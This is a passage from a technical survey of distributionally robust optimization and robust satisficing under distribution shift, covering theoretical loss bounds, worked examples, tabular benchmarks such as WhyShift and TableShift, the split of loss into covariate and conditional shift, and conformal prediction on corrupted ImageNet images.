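Li and colleagues, who proved the bound for ERM in the opening section, also bound the target loss of DRO. Let $J_S$ be the lowest expected loss that any model achieves on the source. With $W$ again for the order-1 Wasserstein distance from source to target and $L$ for the steepest slope of the loss, the full ERM bound is

$$R_T(\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}})\ \le\ J_S+L\,W+e_n,$$

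where $e_n$ is a sampling error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Subtracting the lowest possible target loss from both sides gives the excess loss, which is the form that Li and colleagues use. For DRO with an order-1 ball of radius $\delta$, the bound becomes

$$R_T(\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}})\ \le\ J_S+L\max(0,\,W-\delta)+\Lambda_\delta+e'_n.$$

The distance $W-\delta$ replaces the shift $W$. It is the distance from the target to the nearest member of the ball of radius $\delta$ around the source. A mixture that gives weight $\delta/W$ to the target and the rest to the source achieves this distance, since it lies $\delta$ from the source and $W-\delta$ from the target.

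The guarantee comes with a penalty $\Lambda_\delta$. Let $\theta_S$ be the model with the lowest source loss. Then $\Lambda_\delta$ is the most that an adversary with radius $\delta$ can raise the loss of $\theta_S$ above $J_S$, so it grows with $\delta$.

With unlimited data, the proof takes three steps:

1. Let $Q$ be the member of the ball nearest the target. Moving from $Q$ to the target changes the DRO model's expected loss by at most $L$ times their distance.
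2. The DRO model's loss on $Q$ is at most its worst-case risk.
3. DRO minimizes the worst-case risk, so its model has a worst-case risk no higher than that of $\theta_S$, which is $J_S+\Lambda_\delta$.

For finite samples, Li and colleagues use the dual to compare average losses on the sample and the source. The ball around the sample doesn't have to contain the source, so the error avoids the slow $n^{-1/d}$ rate. But the constants are large. One part of $e'_n$ is $72LD/\sqrt n$, where $D$ is the greatest distance between two possible data points. With $L=D=1$ and 10,000 examples, this part alone is 0.72, although no model's loss can vary by more than 1.

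Ignoring sampling error, suppose $L=1$, the shift is 0.8 and the radius is 0.5. The shift term falls from 0.8 to 0.3, but the penalty can be as large as $L\delta=0.5$, which brings the total to 0.8, the same as for ERM. The bound improves only if the source-optimal model is less sensitive than $L$. If its loss rises by at most 0.4 per unit, the penalty is at most 0.2 and the total is at most 0.5.

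The same condition helps ERM even more. With unlimited data, ERM returns $\theta_S$, whose loss at distance 0.8 is then at most $0.8\times0.4=0.32$ above $J_S$. In general, the mixture argument shows that $\Lambda_W \le L\max(0,W-\delta)+\Lambda_\delta$, so a bound for ERM that uses the sensitivity of $\theta_S$ is always at least as good as the DRO bound. The theorem gives no reason to expect DRO to have a lower loss than ERM on a particular target, and comparing upper bounds could not establish this anyway.

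The two-class example shows how far such bounds can be from the actual loss. Logistic models with slopes up to 4 have $L=4$. If both classes move up by 1, the ERM model's cross-entropy of 0.060 on the source gives a bound of 4.06 on the target, but its actual cross-entropy there is 0.22. A DRO radius of 1 is just large enough to include the target, and the bound is again 4.06. At that radius, however, the robust model has a slope of zero and gives both labels a probability of 50% at every input, so its cross-entropy on the target is 0.69, about three times ERM's.

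### A loss with one variable

Li and colleagues give an example where every term has a simple formula. The model is a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, each data point is a number $z$, and the loss is $|1-\theta z|$. The source always produces $z=1$, so ERM chooses $\theta=1$, which has zero loss on the source. The loss changes by at most $\theta$ per unit of $z$, so $L=1$.

Over a ball of radius $\delta$, the worst-case risk is $1-\theta+\delta\theta$. For any radius below 1, this falls as $\theta$ rises, so DRO gives the same solution as ERM, $\theta=1$. For any radius above 1, DRO gives $\theta=0$, which has a loss of 1 on every target.

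If the target always produces $z=a$, the ERM model's loss is $|a-1|$, which equals the size of the shift, so the term $LW$ cannot be smaller in general. For DRO with a radius of 0.5, the bound is also exact at a shift of 0.8, where the shift term of 0.3 and the penalty of 0.5 add up to the loss. With no shift, the bound is 0.5 but the loss is zero.

### Robust satisficing

A related method does without a boundary. In robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, introduced, the user names an acceptable loss $\tau$ on the training sample, slightly above the lowest possible one. The method then looks for the model with the smallest $k$ such that

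$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta)]\ \le\ \tau+k\,W_1(Q,\hat P_n)\quad\text{for every distribution }Q.$$

Long and colleagues call $k$ the fragility. It limits how fast the loss can grow as the distribution moves away from the sample. The condition covers infinitely many distributions, but as with the Wasserstein dual, it reduces to one search per training example:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_z\big[\ell(\theta;z)-k\,\|z-z_i\|\big]\le\tau.$$

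Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, prove that the smallest $k$ is at most $L$. They also gave the first bound on the method's target loss, but its sampling error shrinks at the slow $n^{-1/d}$ rate. The newer bound by Li and colleagues is

$$R_T(\hat\theta_{\text{RS}})\ \le\ J_S+k\,W+\varepsilon+e''_n,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which $\tau$ exceeds the lowest training loss, and $e''_n$ again shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. DRO reduces the distance in the shift term, while robust satisficing reduces the factor in front of it. A larger $\varepsilon$ allows a smaller $k$ but adds directly to the bound.

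In the one-variable example, a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ gives $\theta=k=1-\varepsilon$. The table uses a DRO radius of 0.5 and $\varepsilon=0.6$, so $\theta=0.4$.

| Target value $a$ | Shift | Loss, ERM and DRO | Loss, robust satisficing | Bound, robust satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| −1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
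| 4 | 3 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 1.80 |

The bound for robust satisficing is below the ERM loss only when the shift exceeds 1. The two targets at distance 0.8 have the same bound, but robust satisficing does much better than ERM on one and worse on the other, so the size of the shift alone does not determine which method is better.

*On the Equivalence and Performance of Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Satisficing* (Wang, Ran and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods produce the same family of solutions when the distance is Wasserstein and the objective is convex. For every target loss $\tau$ in robust satisficing, some radius in distributionally robust optimization gives the same model. In the one-variable example, that radius is 1, where every $\theta$ has the same worst-case risk. Any bound for one method therefore also applies to the other.

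For a linear classifier, robust satisficing means finding the smallest weights whose average loss is at most $\tau$. In the logistic example, accepting a source cross-entropy of 0.079 instead of 0.060 reduces the slope from 4 to 2.2, which gives the same model as DRO with a radius of 0.033. After both classes move up by 1, the satisficing bound for this model is $0.079+2.2=2.28$, while the bound from the DRO theorem is 4.06. Its actual cross-entropy is 0.19, slightly better than ERM's 0.22. But the threshold is still 2, so its error is 8.0%, the same as ERM's.

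*Globalized distributionally robust optimization problems under the moment-based framework* (2020) describes a compromise in which the permitted violation of a constraint grows with the distance from an inner set. Wang and colleagues show that this compromise also has the same family of solutions under their conditions. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) applies robust satisficing to individual outcomes instead of expected costs, limiting how fast an outcome's cost can rise above the target as the outcome moves away from its prediction.

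### Knowing the size or the direction

The differences in practice come from how users set $\delta$ and $\tau$. Li and colleagues compare two kinds of partial knowledge about the shift.

Suppose first that the size of the shift is known but its direction is not. The natural DRO radius is the size of the shift, which makes the shift term zero. For robust satisficing, $\tau$ is set to the worst-case loss of the ERM model within that radius. The penalties of the two methods are then equal up to sampling error, but robust satisficing still has the shift term $kW$, so this comparison favours DRO.

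Now suppose that the direction is known and the user has to guess the size. DRO takes the distance to the guessed target as its radius, while robust satisficing takes the ERM model's loss on that guessed target as $\tau$. The penalty for robust satisficing is lower or equal, again up to sampling error, because it refers to one distribution and not to the worst in a whole ball. Its shift term is also lower if

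$$\frac{\text{guessed distance}}{\text{true distance}}\ \le\ 1-\frac kL.$$

With $L=1$ and $k=0.4$, this requires the guess to be at most 60% of the true shift. If the guess is at least as large as the true shift, DRO has no shift term but a larger penalty, and the theory does not determine which total is smaller. If the known direction is also the worst possible one, the penalties are equal and DRO has the smaller bound even when the guess is somewhat too small.

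Li and colleagues tested these predictions on a seller who orders two products before knowing demand. Each product has a mean demand of 50 and a standard deviation of 2. A leftover unit of either product costs 1, and a missing unit costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. An unrestricted Wasserstein ball would give the same orders as ERM, because the adversary can add the same amount to the cost of every order. They therefore let the adversary change only the mean demands.

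When the size of the shift was known and 500 directions were drawn at random for each size, DRO generally had lower costs than robust satisficing. Robust satisficing was also worse than ERM overall. The DRO orders favoured the second product, so they helped greatly when demand for that product rose but could do harm when demand for the first rose.

In the tests where the direction of the shift was known, its true size was 16, and the guesses of its size ranged from a third of that to four times that. When demand rose mainly for the second product and the guess was much too low, both robust methods could improve on ERM, and robust satisficing could do best. DRO did better than robust satisficing once the guess was too high. When demand rose mainly for the first product, DRO stayed close to ERM for small guesses, while robust satisficing quickly got worse as the guess grew. Knowing the direction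 of a shift is therefore not enough if the method usually adjusts in the wrong direction.

A larger simulation had ten stores that could order stock in advance, ship it to each other, or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Demand rose in a known direction, but the size of the rise had to be guessed. When the guess was far too low, both robust methods generally cost less than ERM, and robust satisficing cost the least. When the guess was too high and advance orders were priced at 5 per unit, DRO led to far too much stock and cost much more than either alternative. At higher advance-order prices, DRO could cost less than robust satisficing.

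These experiments compare rules for using a guess more than the methods themselves, since the two methods could agree under other settings. One method's setting can still need more careful tuning than the other's. In a regression test, Li, Xu and Zhan varied each parameter by up to 15% around its best value. The squared error rose to as much as 0.30 for DRO, compared with 0.125 for robust satisficing.

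### Inputs that the source never produces

The bounds above have no counterpart for the KL divergence, which is infinite for any target with new inputs. The satisficing condition would therefore permit an infinite loss on that target. Li, Xu and Zhan give this as their reason for using the Wasserstein distance. A short version of *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* also treats f-divergences. With these, the training condition contains only losses at training examples, so it is the same for two models that agree on those examples, even if they differ everywhere else. The guarantee for f-divergences requires a source with finitely many possible outcomes and no shift.

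Total variation distance stays finite for new inputs. For a loss between 0 and 1, the target risk exceeds the source risk by at most this distance. This bound covers the zero-one loss, which the Lipschitz bounds do not. If both normal classes move up by 1, the distance is 0.38, so the threshold at 2 has an error of at most 41%, although the actual error is 8.0%. If all the target's inputs are new, the distance is 1 and the bound is 100%, even if every input has moved by only a millionth.

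New inputs are not rare. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that the source does not cover the target in many high-dimensional problems.

### When the label rule changes

*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) presents a classical bound with one term for the change in inputs and another for the change in the labelling function. No method that uses only source data can control the second term. Suppose two possible targets have the same inputs as the source, but their labels are opposite to each other in a region containing a share $p$ of those inputs. The training data are identical in both cases, so the learner returns the same model. Its errors in that region, as shares of all inputs, add up to $p$ across the two targets, so its error rate on one of them is at least $p/2$, or 50% if the region covers all inputs.

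This is consistent with the Wasserstein bounds, because changing labels also increases the distance between source and target. If the ball fixes the labels, the distance is infinite and the bound is vacuous. If changing a label has a finite transport cost, the bound holds but can be very large. Reversing all the labels in the two-class example raises the ERM model's cross-entropy from 0.060 to about 8.

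Access to unlabelled target inputs does not guarantee low error on the target. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) constructs pairs of tasks that look identical to a learner with labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Reweighting the source to match the target's inputs greatly improves the result on one task and makes it much worse on the other. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that matching feature distributions while keeping source error low does not guarantee low target error either.

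This can fail even in a simple case. Suppose the source inputs lie between 0 and 1, and those above 0.5 have the upper label. The target inputs lie between 2 and 3, and those below 2.5 have the upper label. Subtracting 2 from the target inputs matches the two distributions perfectly, but the source classifier is then wrong on every target input.

Unlabelled inputs can still help when other assumptions limit how the labels may change. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (2012), Ben-David and Urner describe settings where unlabelled inputs reduce the number of labelled examples a learner needs. But even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

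Robust training can do well under a changed label rule if the change happens to match the method's own tendencies. In their regression test, Li, Xu and Zhan kept the inputs the same and moved the true coefficients from 2 and −1 towards zero. Under the larger changes, robust satisficing almost always had a lower error than ERM. They say they chose this kind of change because robust methods tend to produce smaller coefficients. If the true coefficients had grown instead, the same tendency would have moved the model away from them.

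### Knowledge that moves the centre

In *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021) call learning under an arbitrary, unknown shift "hopeless" and assume partial knowledge of the target distribution. For example, a hospital may know that the average age in the general population is between 40 and 45, although its training data come mostly from older men. Among all distributions that fit this knowledge, they take the one with the smallest KL divergence from the training data and build a KL ambiguity set around it to allow for sampling error.

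The error depends heavily on what is known about the target. Suppose someone knows that the average of each normal class has risen by 1 and that the classes are still equally common. The nearest distribution that fits is exactly the original with both classes moved up by 1, so the best threshold becomes 3 and the error returns to 2.3%. If they know only that the average of all inputs has risen from 2 to 3, the nearest distribution gives more weight to higher inputs, whatever their labels. The relation of label to input does not change, so the threshold stays at 2 and the error on the actual target is 8.0%.

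The guarantee of Sutter and colleagues applies to the distribution nearest to the training distribution that fits what is known about the target. It carries over to deployment only if the target is that distribution.

Labelled deployment data allow a more direct correction. For numerical outcomes, *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses held-out data to move the ambiguity set. For each held-out outcome, it computes the probability that the prediction model gave to values no higher than that outcome. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the model is right. When they are uneven, the method estimates how to move outcomes to correct the mismatch and applies that movement to every distribution in the set. If the model predicts a mean of 0 but the outcomes have a mean of 1 and the same spread, the correction adds 1.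 The correction protects against a shift only if the held-out data already contain it.

### Guarantees for single predictions

If the label rule stays the same and belongs to a known class of rules, a learner can certify some predictions on any target distribution. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) consider every rule in the class that fits the training data perfectly. If all these rules agree on an input, their prediction must be correct. The learner gives no guarantee for other inputs.

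In this example, the two normal classes are cut off at a distance of 1.5 from their means, the true rule is a threshold, and the sample includes inputs at the inner edges, 1.5 and 2.5. Every threshold between 1.5 and 2.5 then fits the training data, so the learner can certify predictions outside that interval. If both classes move up by 1, a threshold at 2.5 still separates them and every certified prediction is correct, but about 14% of the shifted inputs fall inside the interval and get no guarantee. If both classes move up by 1.5, the lower class reaches 3 and no single threshold fits both source and target. The learner then wrongly certifies lower-class inputs between 2.5 and 3 as belonging to the upper class.

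## Measured performance on real and growing shifts

The theory bounds the loss for a shift of a given size but does not identify which shifts occur in practice. The broadest test on real shifts uses tabular data, where researchers can train a model on data from one place or year and apply it to another. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the WhyShift testbed for this purpose. The August 2025 revision, by Wang, Liu, Cui and Namkoong, covers 8 datasets, 172 source-target pairs, and 45 methods in 90,000 configurations.

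In the 2025 results, robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and their performance varied greatly with the type of shift. The model class and the method of selecting hyperparameters (the settings fixed before training) mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius. Conditional shift was the most common type.

The 2023 version is smaller, with five main datasets, 22 methods and about 86,000 configurations, but it describes individual shifts in detail. Liu and colleagues ran each method with 200 configurations on each pair and kept the one that was most accurate on held-out source data. The robust methods were CVaR, chi-squared DRO, the trimmed versions of both, and group DRO. The ordinary methods included logistic regression, neural networks and tree ensembles such as XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

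DRO was competitive on three of the seven shifts chosen for close study and fell behind on the other four. Tree ensembles were among the best methods on six. They lost about as much accuracy between source and target as other methods did, so their advantage probably comes from fitting the source better.

Liu and colleagues also argue that older tabular benchmarks contain little conditional shift. They measure this by relative regret, which is the target error of a source-trained model divided by the lowest achievable target error, minus 1. In the two-class example, the relative regret is zero when the inputs move to between 1.5 and 2.5, because the threshold at 2 is still the best one. The regret is about 2.5 when both classes move up by 1. The regret was small for shifts between demographic groups in five widely used benchmarks, such as from white men to non-white women in census data. A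 method can therefore score well on those benchmarks without being able to handle a changed label rule.

### Dividing the loss between two kinds of shift

The attribution of losses to covariate or conditional shift comes from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Take a fixed model, and let $\ell_S(x)$ be its expected loss at input $x$ when the label follows the source rule, and $\ell_T(x)$ its expected loss when the label follows the target rule. The two can be compared only at inputs that occur in both distributions. The method therefore builds a shared input distribution $H$ from the source density $s$ and the target density $t$:

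$$h(x)\ \propto\ \frac{s(x)\,t(x)}{s(x)+t(x)}.$$

This density is high where both $s$ and $t$ are high, and close to zero where either is. The change in expected loss then splits into three terms,

$$R_T-R_S=\big(\mathbb E_H[\ell_S]-\mathbb E_S[\ell_S]\big)+\big(\mathbb E_H[\ell_T]-\mathbb E_H[\ell_S]\big)+\big(\mathbb E_T[\ell_T]-\mathbb E_H[\ell_T]\big).$$

The middle term measures conditional shift because only the label rule changes, and the outer terms together measure covariate shift because only the inputs change.

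Estimating these terms requires labelled data from both distributions, but not their densities. One trains a classifier on equal numbers of source and target inputs to tell them apart. If it gives input $x$ a probability $\pi(x)$ of coming from the target, weighting source examples by $\pi(x)$ and target examples by $1-\pi(x)$ makes both samples follow $H$. Inputs that the classifier cannot confidently assign to either distribution count most.

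When both normal classes move up by 1, the error at the threshold of 2 rises from 2.3% to 8.0%. On the shared inputs, the error is 3.3% with the source's labels and 9.0% with the target's, so conditional shift adds 5.7 percentage points. This is the entire increase, because the two covariate terms are about +1 and −1 points and cancel.

The separate terms point to different remedies. *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a 2024 talk by Namkoong, illustrates this with models that predict employment from census data. If people under 25 are over-represented in the training data, much of the loss of accuracy falls in the first term, and reweighting the data may help. If the training data contain nobody over 25, the loss falls in the last term, and the remedy is to collect and label data on older people. If a model is trained in West Virginia without information on education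 and then used in Maryland, the loss falls in the middle term, because education affects employment, and the remedy is to record education.

When an input appears only in the target, the method counts a high loss as covariate shift, whether it comes from a harder input or a different label rule. It may therefore understate conditional shift when source and target overlap little.

### Conditional shift dominates in tables

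The table lists eight shifts from the 2023 version. The drop in accuracy is that of the best XGBoost model, in percentage points. The last column shows how well a straight line predicts target accuracy from source accuracy across all configurations of the 22 methods, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Task | Source and target | Drop | Share from conditional shift | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
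| Income above $50,000 | California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York State, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
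| Income above $50,000 | Mostly younger to mostly older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift by changing the proportion of people under 25 in Californian data, because they found few natural shifts where changes in the inputs caused most of the performance drop. In their introduction, they attribute the drop mainly to conditional shift in 80% of the 169 pairs where performance fell by more than 8 points. In their detailed results, conditional shift caused more than half the drop in 87% of the pairs, and more than 60% of it in 70%. These figures are from 2023, and the revision's 172 pairs are a different count.

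Earlier work on image classifiers found that a model's accuracy on shifted data rises almost in a straight line with its accuracy on the original data. In the table, a straight line fits well only for the two shifts where covariate shift dominates. But the share of conditional shift does not determine the fit on its own, because the taxi data have the largest share and a better fit than the accident data.

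The results of *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) appear to contradict this, but the two benchmarks may be using different names for some of the same changes. TableShift compares 19 types of model, including DRO, on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas such as finance, education and healthcare. Source and target accuracy rose together, and changes in how common each label was accounted for most of the remaining gap. But a label shift also changes the probability of a label given the input, so the method of Cai and colleagues would count part of it as conditional shift.

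WhyShift's natural shifts are mostly geographic, and three of its five original datasets come from one American survey. The finding that conditional shift dominates is well supported for predictions about people in different states. The table's only natural shift over time, from 2010 to 2017, was mainly a covariate shift.

### The model matters more than the set

In the 2023 comparison of DRO with other methods, all the DRO methods used neural networks, while the methods for fairness and for rare classes mostly used XGBoost. A difference in performance between DRO and XGBoost could therefore come from the robust objective or from the neural network.

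Namkoong's talk reports an analysis of 10,000 DRO models that differ in model class (linear models, neural networks or trees), in the type and radius of the ambiguity set, and in the rule for selecting hyperparameters. The analysis also accounts for differences between tasks and states. Model class had the largest effect, and trees did much better than the other two classes. The ambiguity set had an inconsistent effect, helping with one outcome but not another. DRO was unreliable even when models were scored by their accuracy in the worst state, the kind of measure DRO aims to improve.

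The selection rule matters because DRO has more settings than ordinary training and is sensitive to them. Liu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing among configurations on the shift from California to Puerto Rico. Three used only source data and gave similar results, whether they chose by average accuracy, the smallest gap between subgroups, or accuracy on the worst subgroup. The fourth chose by accuracy on labelled target data and substantially improved both DRO and tree ensembles. The candidates therefore included good robust models that the source-only rules failed to identify.

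In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye identify the way data are split into training and validation sets as a key reason why neural networks for tabular data perform worse when the data change over time.

### Worst cases that resemble no real target

DRO helps most if real targets look something like the worst-case distribution it trains on. Namkoong tested this with income data, taking the worst-case distribution from a DRO model trained on California and testing ordinary logistic regressions trained on individual states on it. Accuracy was low, even for the regression trained on California. This suggests that the worst case did not resemble any of these states, since a regression trained on a similar state should have done well.

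Namkoong also trained tree ensembles directly on the worst-case distribution of a KL ball. On public health insurance, this raised accuracy in the worst of the 50 target states, so the worst-case distribution did contain something useful about that state, but overall target accuracy fell considerably.

The two-class example suggests how such training can go wrong. A KL ball of radius 0.5 around the source contains the version with both classes moved up by 1. Under the zero-one loss, the worst-case distribution for the threshold at 2 gives each misclassified example about 17 times the weight of a correct one. Between 1.3 and 2.7, this reweighting makes the rarer label at each input the more common one. A flexible model trained on that distribution would learn to predict the label that is rarer in the source throughout that range. Its error would be 7.9% on the source and 14% on the moved classes,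 compared with 2.3% and 8.0% for the threshold at 2.

The adversary has found a change in the label rule that is more damaging than the real one and unrelated to it. Namkoong objects that researchers usually choose ambiguity sets for mathematical convenience and leave the details to whoever applies them. The alternative in the talk is to study how distributions actually differ and build the set from those differences.

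Two case studies test this with support vector machines. The first trains on people under 25 and targets older age groups. The adversary may change only the variables whose distributions differ most between age groups, and the score is accuracy in the worst age group. The second studies public health insurance in Nebraska and Louisiana. The main difference between the states is the relation between income and insurance, and the ambiguity set allows selected variables and the label to change together.

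Ambiguity sets restricted to the variables that shift could do better than sets that let everything change, but performance varied a lot with the variables selected. Choosing them also requires information that ordinary DRO doesn't need, which has to come from comparing the groups or from labelled data from Louisiana. When labelled target data is available, the ambiguity set has to be compared with simpler uses of the same data.

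### A missing question on a form

Liu and colleagues studied one such use on the income task. They trained a model on data from 20,000 people in California and assumed that 4,000 labelled examples from Puerto Rico became available after deployment. To find where the label rule had changed, they fitted one model to each place, weighting both samples towards inputs found in both places. They then used a small decision tree to predict where the two models disagreed most.

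For XGBoost, the disagreement was largest among college graduates who worked at least 35 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. These jobs usually depend on communication, and Puerto Rico is mainly Spanish-speaking. The dataset left out how well people spoke English, so Liu and colleagues added it to the inputs from the underlying survey.

Accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.4% to 79.7%, while accuracy in California stayed at about 82%. The drop between them shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, and target accuracy improved for all 22 methods. In California, few people in these jobs speak English badly, so leaving out the question about English ability barely affects accuracy there. In Puerto Rico many do, and the old model could not distinguish them from people who speak it well.

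The same question did not significantly improve results in South Dakota, where language does not explain the difference from California. Whether a feature helps therefore depends on the target, as it does for an ambiguity set. Liu and colleagues call the study an illustration rather than a rigorous analysis, and they found the feature only after seeing labelled examples from Puerto Rico.

They also tried adding 250 labelled people from Puerto Rico to the training data. For the five ordinary models they tested, choosing these people from the region of strong disagreement, where the label rule differs, improved accuracy more than choosing them at random.

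### Thirty-two labelled examples

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested whether a pretrained language model can make up for missing variables. They wrote each row of a table as sentences giving the name and value of each feature, and passed the text through a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model returned an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text, and a small neural network learned to predict the label from it. The hope is that the language model's general knowledge helps account for what the table leaves out.

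The test covers 7,650 pairs of American states on three of the WhyShift tasks. It has more pairs and more configurations (261,000) than the 2025 revision, but fewer datasets and methods. The 22 methods include DRO with KL, chi-squared and Wasserstein sets, CVaR and a combined set. The table shows how often the network with embeddings beat every method that used the original columns, counting only pairs where the best method led by more than one point.

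| Task | No training on target data | Fine-tuned on 32 target examples |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Moved house | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

Fine-tuning here means continuing to train the small network while the language model stays fixed. It helped most where the label rule had changed most. On the insurance task, the average gain in macro F1, which weights both labels equally, was 1.2 points over all 2,550 pairs and 5.4 over the 500 with the strongest conditional shift. On those 500 pairs, the fine-tuned network scored 2.2 points higher than XGBoost, but without fine-tuning, the network did worse with the embeddings than with the original columns.

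All methods also used 32 labelled target examples to select their hyperparameters, so the fine-tuned network used 64 in total. Zeng and colleagues checked whether the extra labels explained the gain by using all 64 for selection. Splitting them between selection and fine-tuning was clearly better on two tasks and only marginally better on income.

Giving the network extra text about each state's economy, from Wikipedia or GPT-4, helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The fine-tuning method made little difference in most cases.

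The comparison leaves open whether DRO would help with embeddings, because Zeng and colleagues trained the robust methods only on the original columns and did not fine-tune them on target data. The results show that a small number of target labels can correct some conditional shifts that source data alone cannot reveal. The language-model baselines are from 2024 or earlier, and later models may need fewer examples.

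### Increasing the shift step by step

A test on one target measures performance at only one size of shift. *Beyond Static Evaluations of* (2023) argued that researchers should instead measure how well a model generalizes as the shift grows. In that early study, both group DRO and ERM lost accuracy as the shift increased.

In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used graded shifts to test methods with an explicit shift budget. The shifts were Gaussian noise, motion blur and fog from ImageNet-C, which adds artificial corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity.

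These methods leave the classifier unchanged but output a set of labels instead of one. In conformal prediction, each label gets a score, here 1 minus the probability the network gives it, and the set contains every label whose score is below a threshold. The threshold comes from the scores of the true labels on calibration data. If 90% of those scores lie below the threshold, about 90% of new images from the same distribution will have their true label in the set. This proportion is called the coverage. Listing all 1,000 labels would give full coverage, so the sets must also be small to be useful.

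Long and colleagues aimed for a coverage of at least 90% with 90% confidence, meaning that at most one calibration sample in ten should give a threshold that is too low. The shift budget has two parts. Corruption may move every true label's score by up to $\eta=0.002$, and may move a share $\rho=2\%$ of the scores by any amount. With 1,000 clean calibration images, the conformal method then uses the following quantile of the clean scores:

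$$0.90+\sqrt{\frac{\log 10}{2\times1000}}+0.02\approx0.954.$$

The square root allows for sampling error and the last term for the shift. Adding $\eta$ to that quantile gives the threshold. The DRO version handles sampling error differently, adding a Wasserstein radius of 0.02 as well as $\eta$ to the 92% quantile.

With no allowance for shift, average coverage under Gaussian noise fell from 87% at severity 1 to 50% at severity 5. The conformal method with the shift budget met its target at severities 1 and 2 for all three corruptions but did worse at higher severities. Its success at severity 1 partly reflects tuning, because Long and colleagues chose the budget so that a related method would reach 90% average coverage there. The result at severity 2 is stronger evidence because they did not tune the budget to that severity.

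The proof bounds how far coverage can fall when a shift exceeds the budget. With 90% confidence, the threshold covers at least 92% of clean images before the shift, and each percentage point of scores that moves too far lowers coverage by at most one point. If 10% of the scores move too far instead of 2%, coverage is still at least 82%.

At severity 5, Gaussian noise pushed about 40% of the scores over a threshold that covers 90% of clean images, twenty times the share allowed. The theorem requires $\rho$ to be below the permitted error rate of 10%, so no valid $\rho$ could account for a change that large. A larger $\eta$ would have to account for the rest, and because scores cannot exceed 1, a large enough $\eta$ admits every label.

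The DRO version reaches this limit early. Whenever the 92% quantile of the clean scores is above 0.978, the DRO threshold exceeds 1 and the set contains all 1,000 labels. Under the mildest motion blur, this happened in 34% of trials, and the median set had 10.7 labels. The conformal method met the coverage target in every trial with a median of 6.8 labels and never returned all 1,000.

At severity 5, the DRO version still reached 90% coverage in roughly 40% of trials, more than any other method, but it did so by returning sets that contained every label. Coverage alone would therefore make DRO look like the most robust method in the study. Even on clean images, a DRO method with a radius of 0.03 returned every label in 6% of trials, which raised its average set size from 3.0 to 63.1.

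These radii were also tuned. The radius certified by the theory depends on the lowest density of the scores, which is usually unknown, and a radius chosen any other way loses the guarantee for the source. Long and colleagues recommend the conformal method as the default when there is no shift, but say DRO can be useful when calibration data are scarce and a few extreme scores would push the conformal threshold too high.

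### Where DRO has helped

Namkoong considers DRO useful when a real shift has a short description, such as a change in the mix of demographic groups. The talk gives the example of a text-completion service. If its suggestions work poorly for a minority of users, some of them leave, the next round of training data contains fewer of their messages, and the suggestions get worse still. The future mix of users is unknown, but it is a reweighting of people already in the data. In 2018 work by Hashimoto and colleagues, robust training limited the decline in the minority's share and kept performance more uniform over time.

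The gains of group DRO on photographs of birds and faces also came under shifts in the mix of groups, as did those of Kim, Jo and Chae with the pretrained model TabPFN-3 in 2026. DRO has also done well on some shifts in the inputs themselves, such as those between regions in the clinical data that Duan and colleagues used. In these successes, the training data already contain the relation between input and label that the target needs, in a small group or at nearby inputs, and the ambiguity set puts more emphasis on it in training. The Californian income data contained too little about the effect of language because the form had no question about it, and reweighting the existing rows could not add that information.
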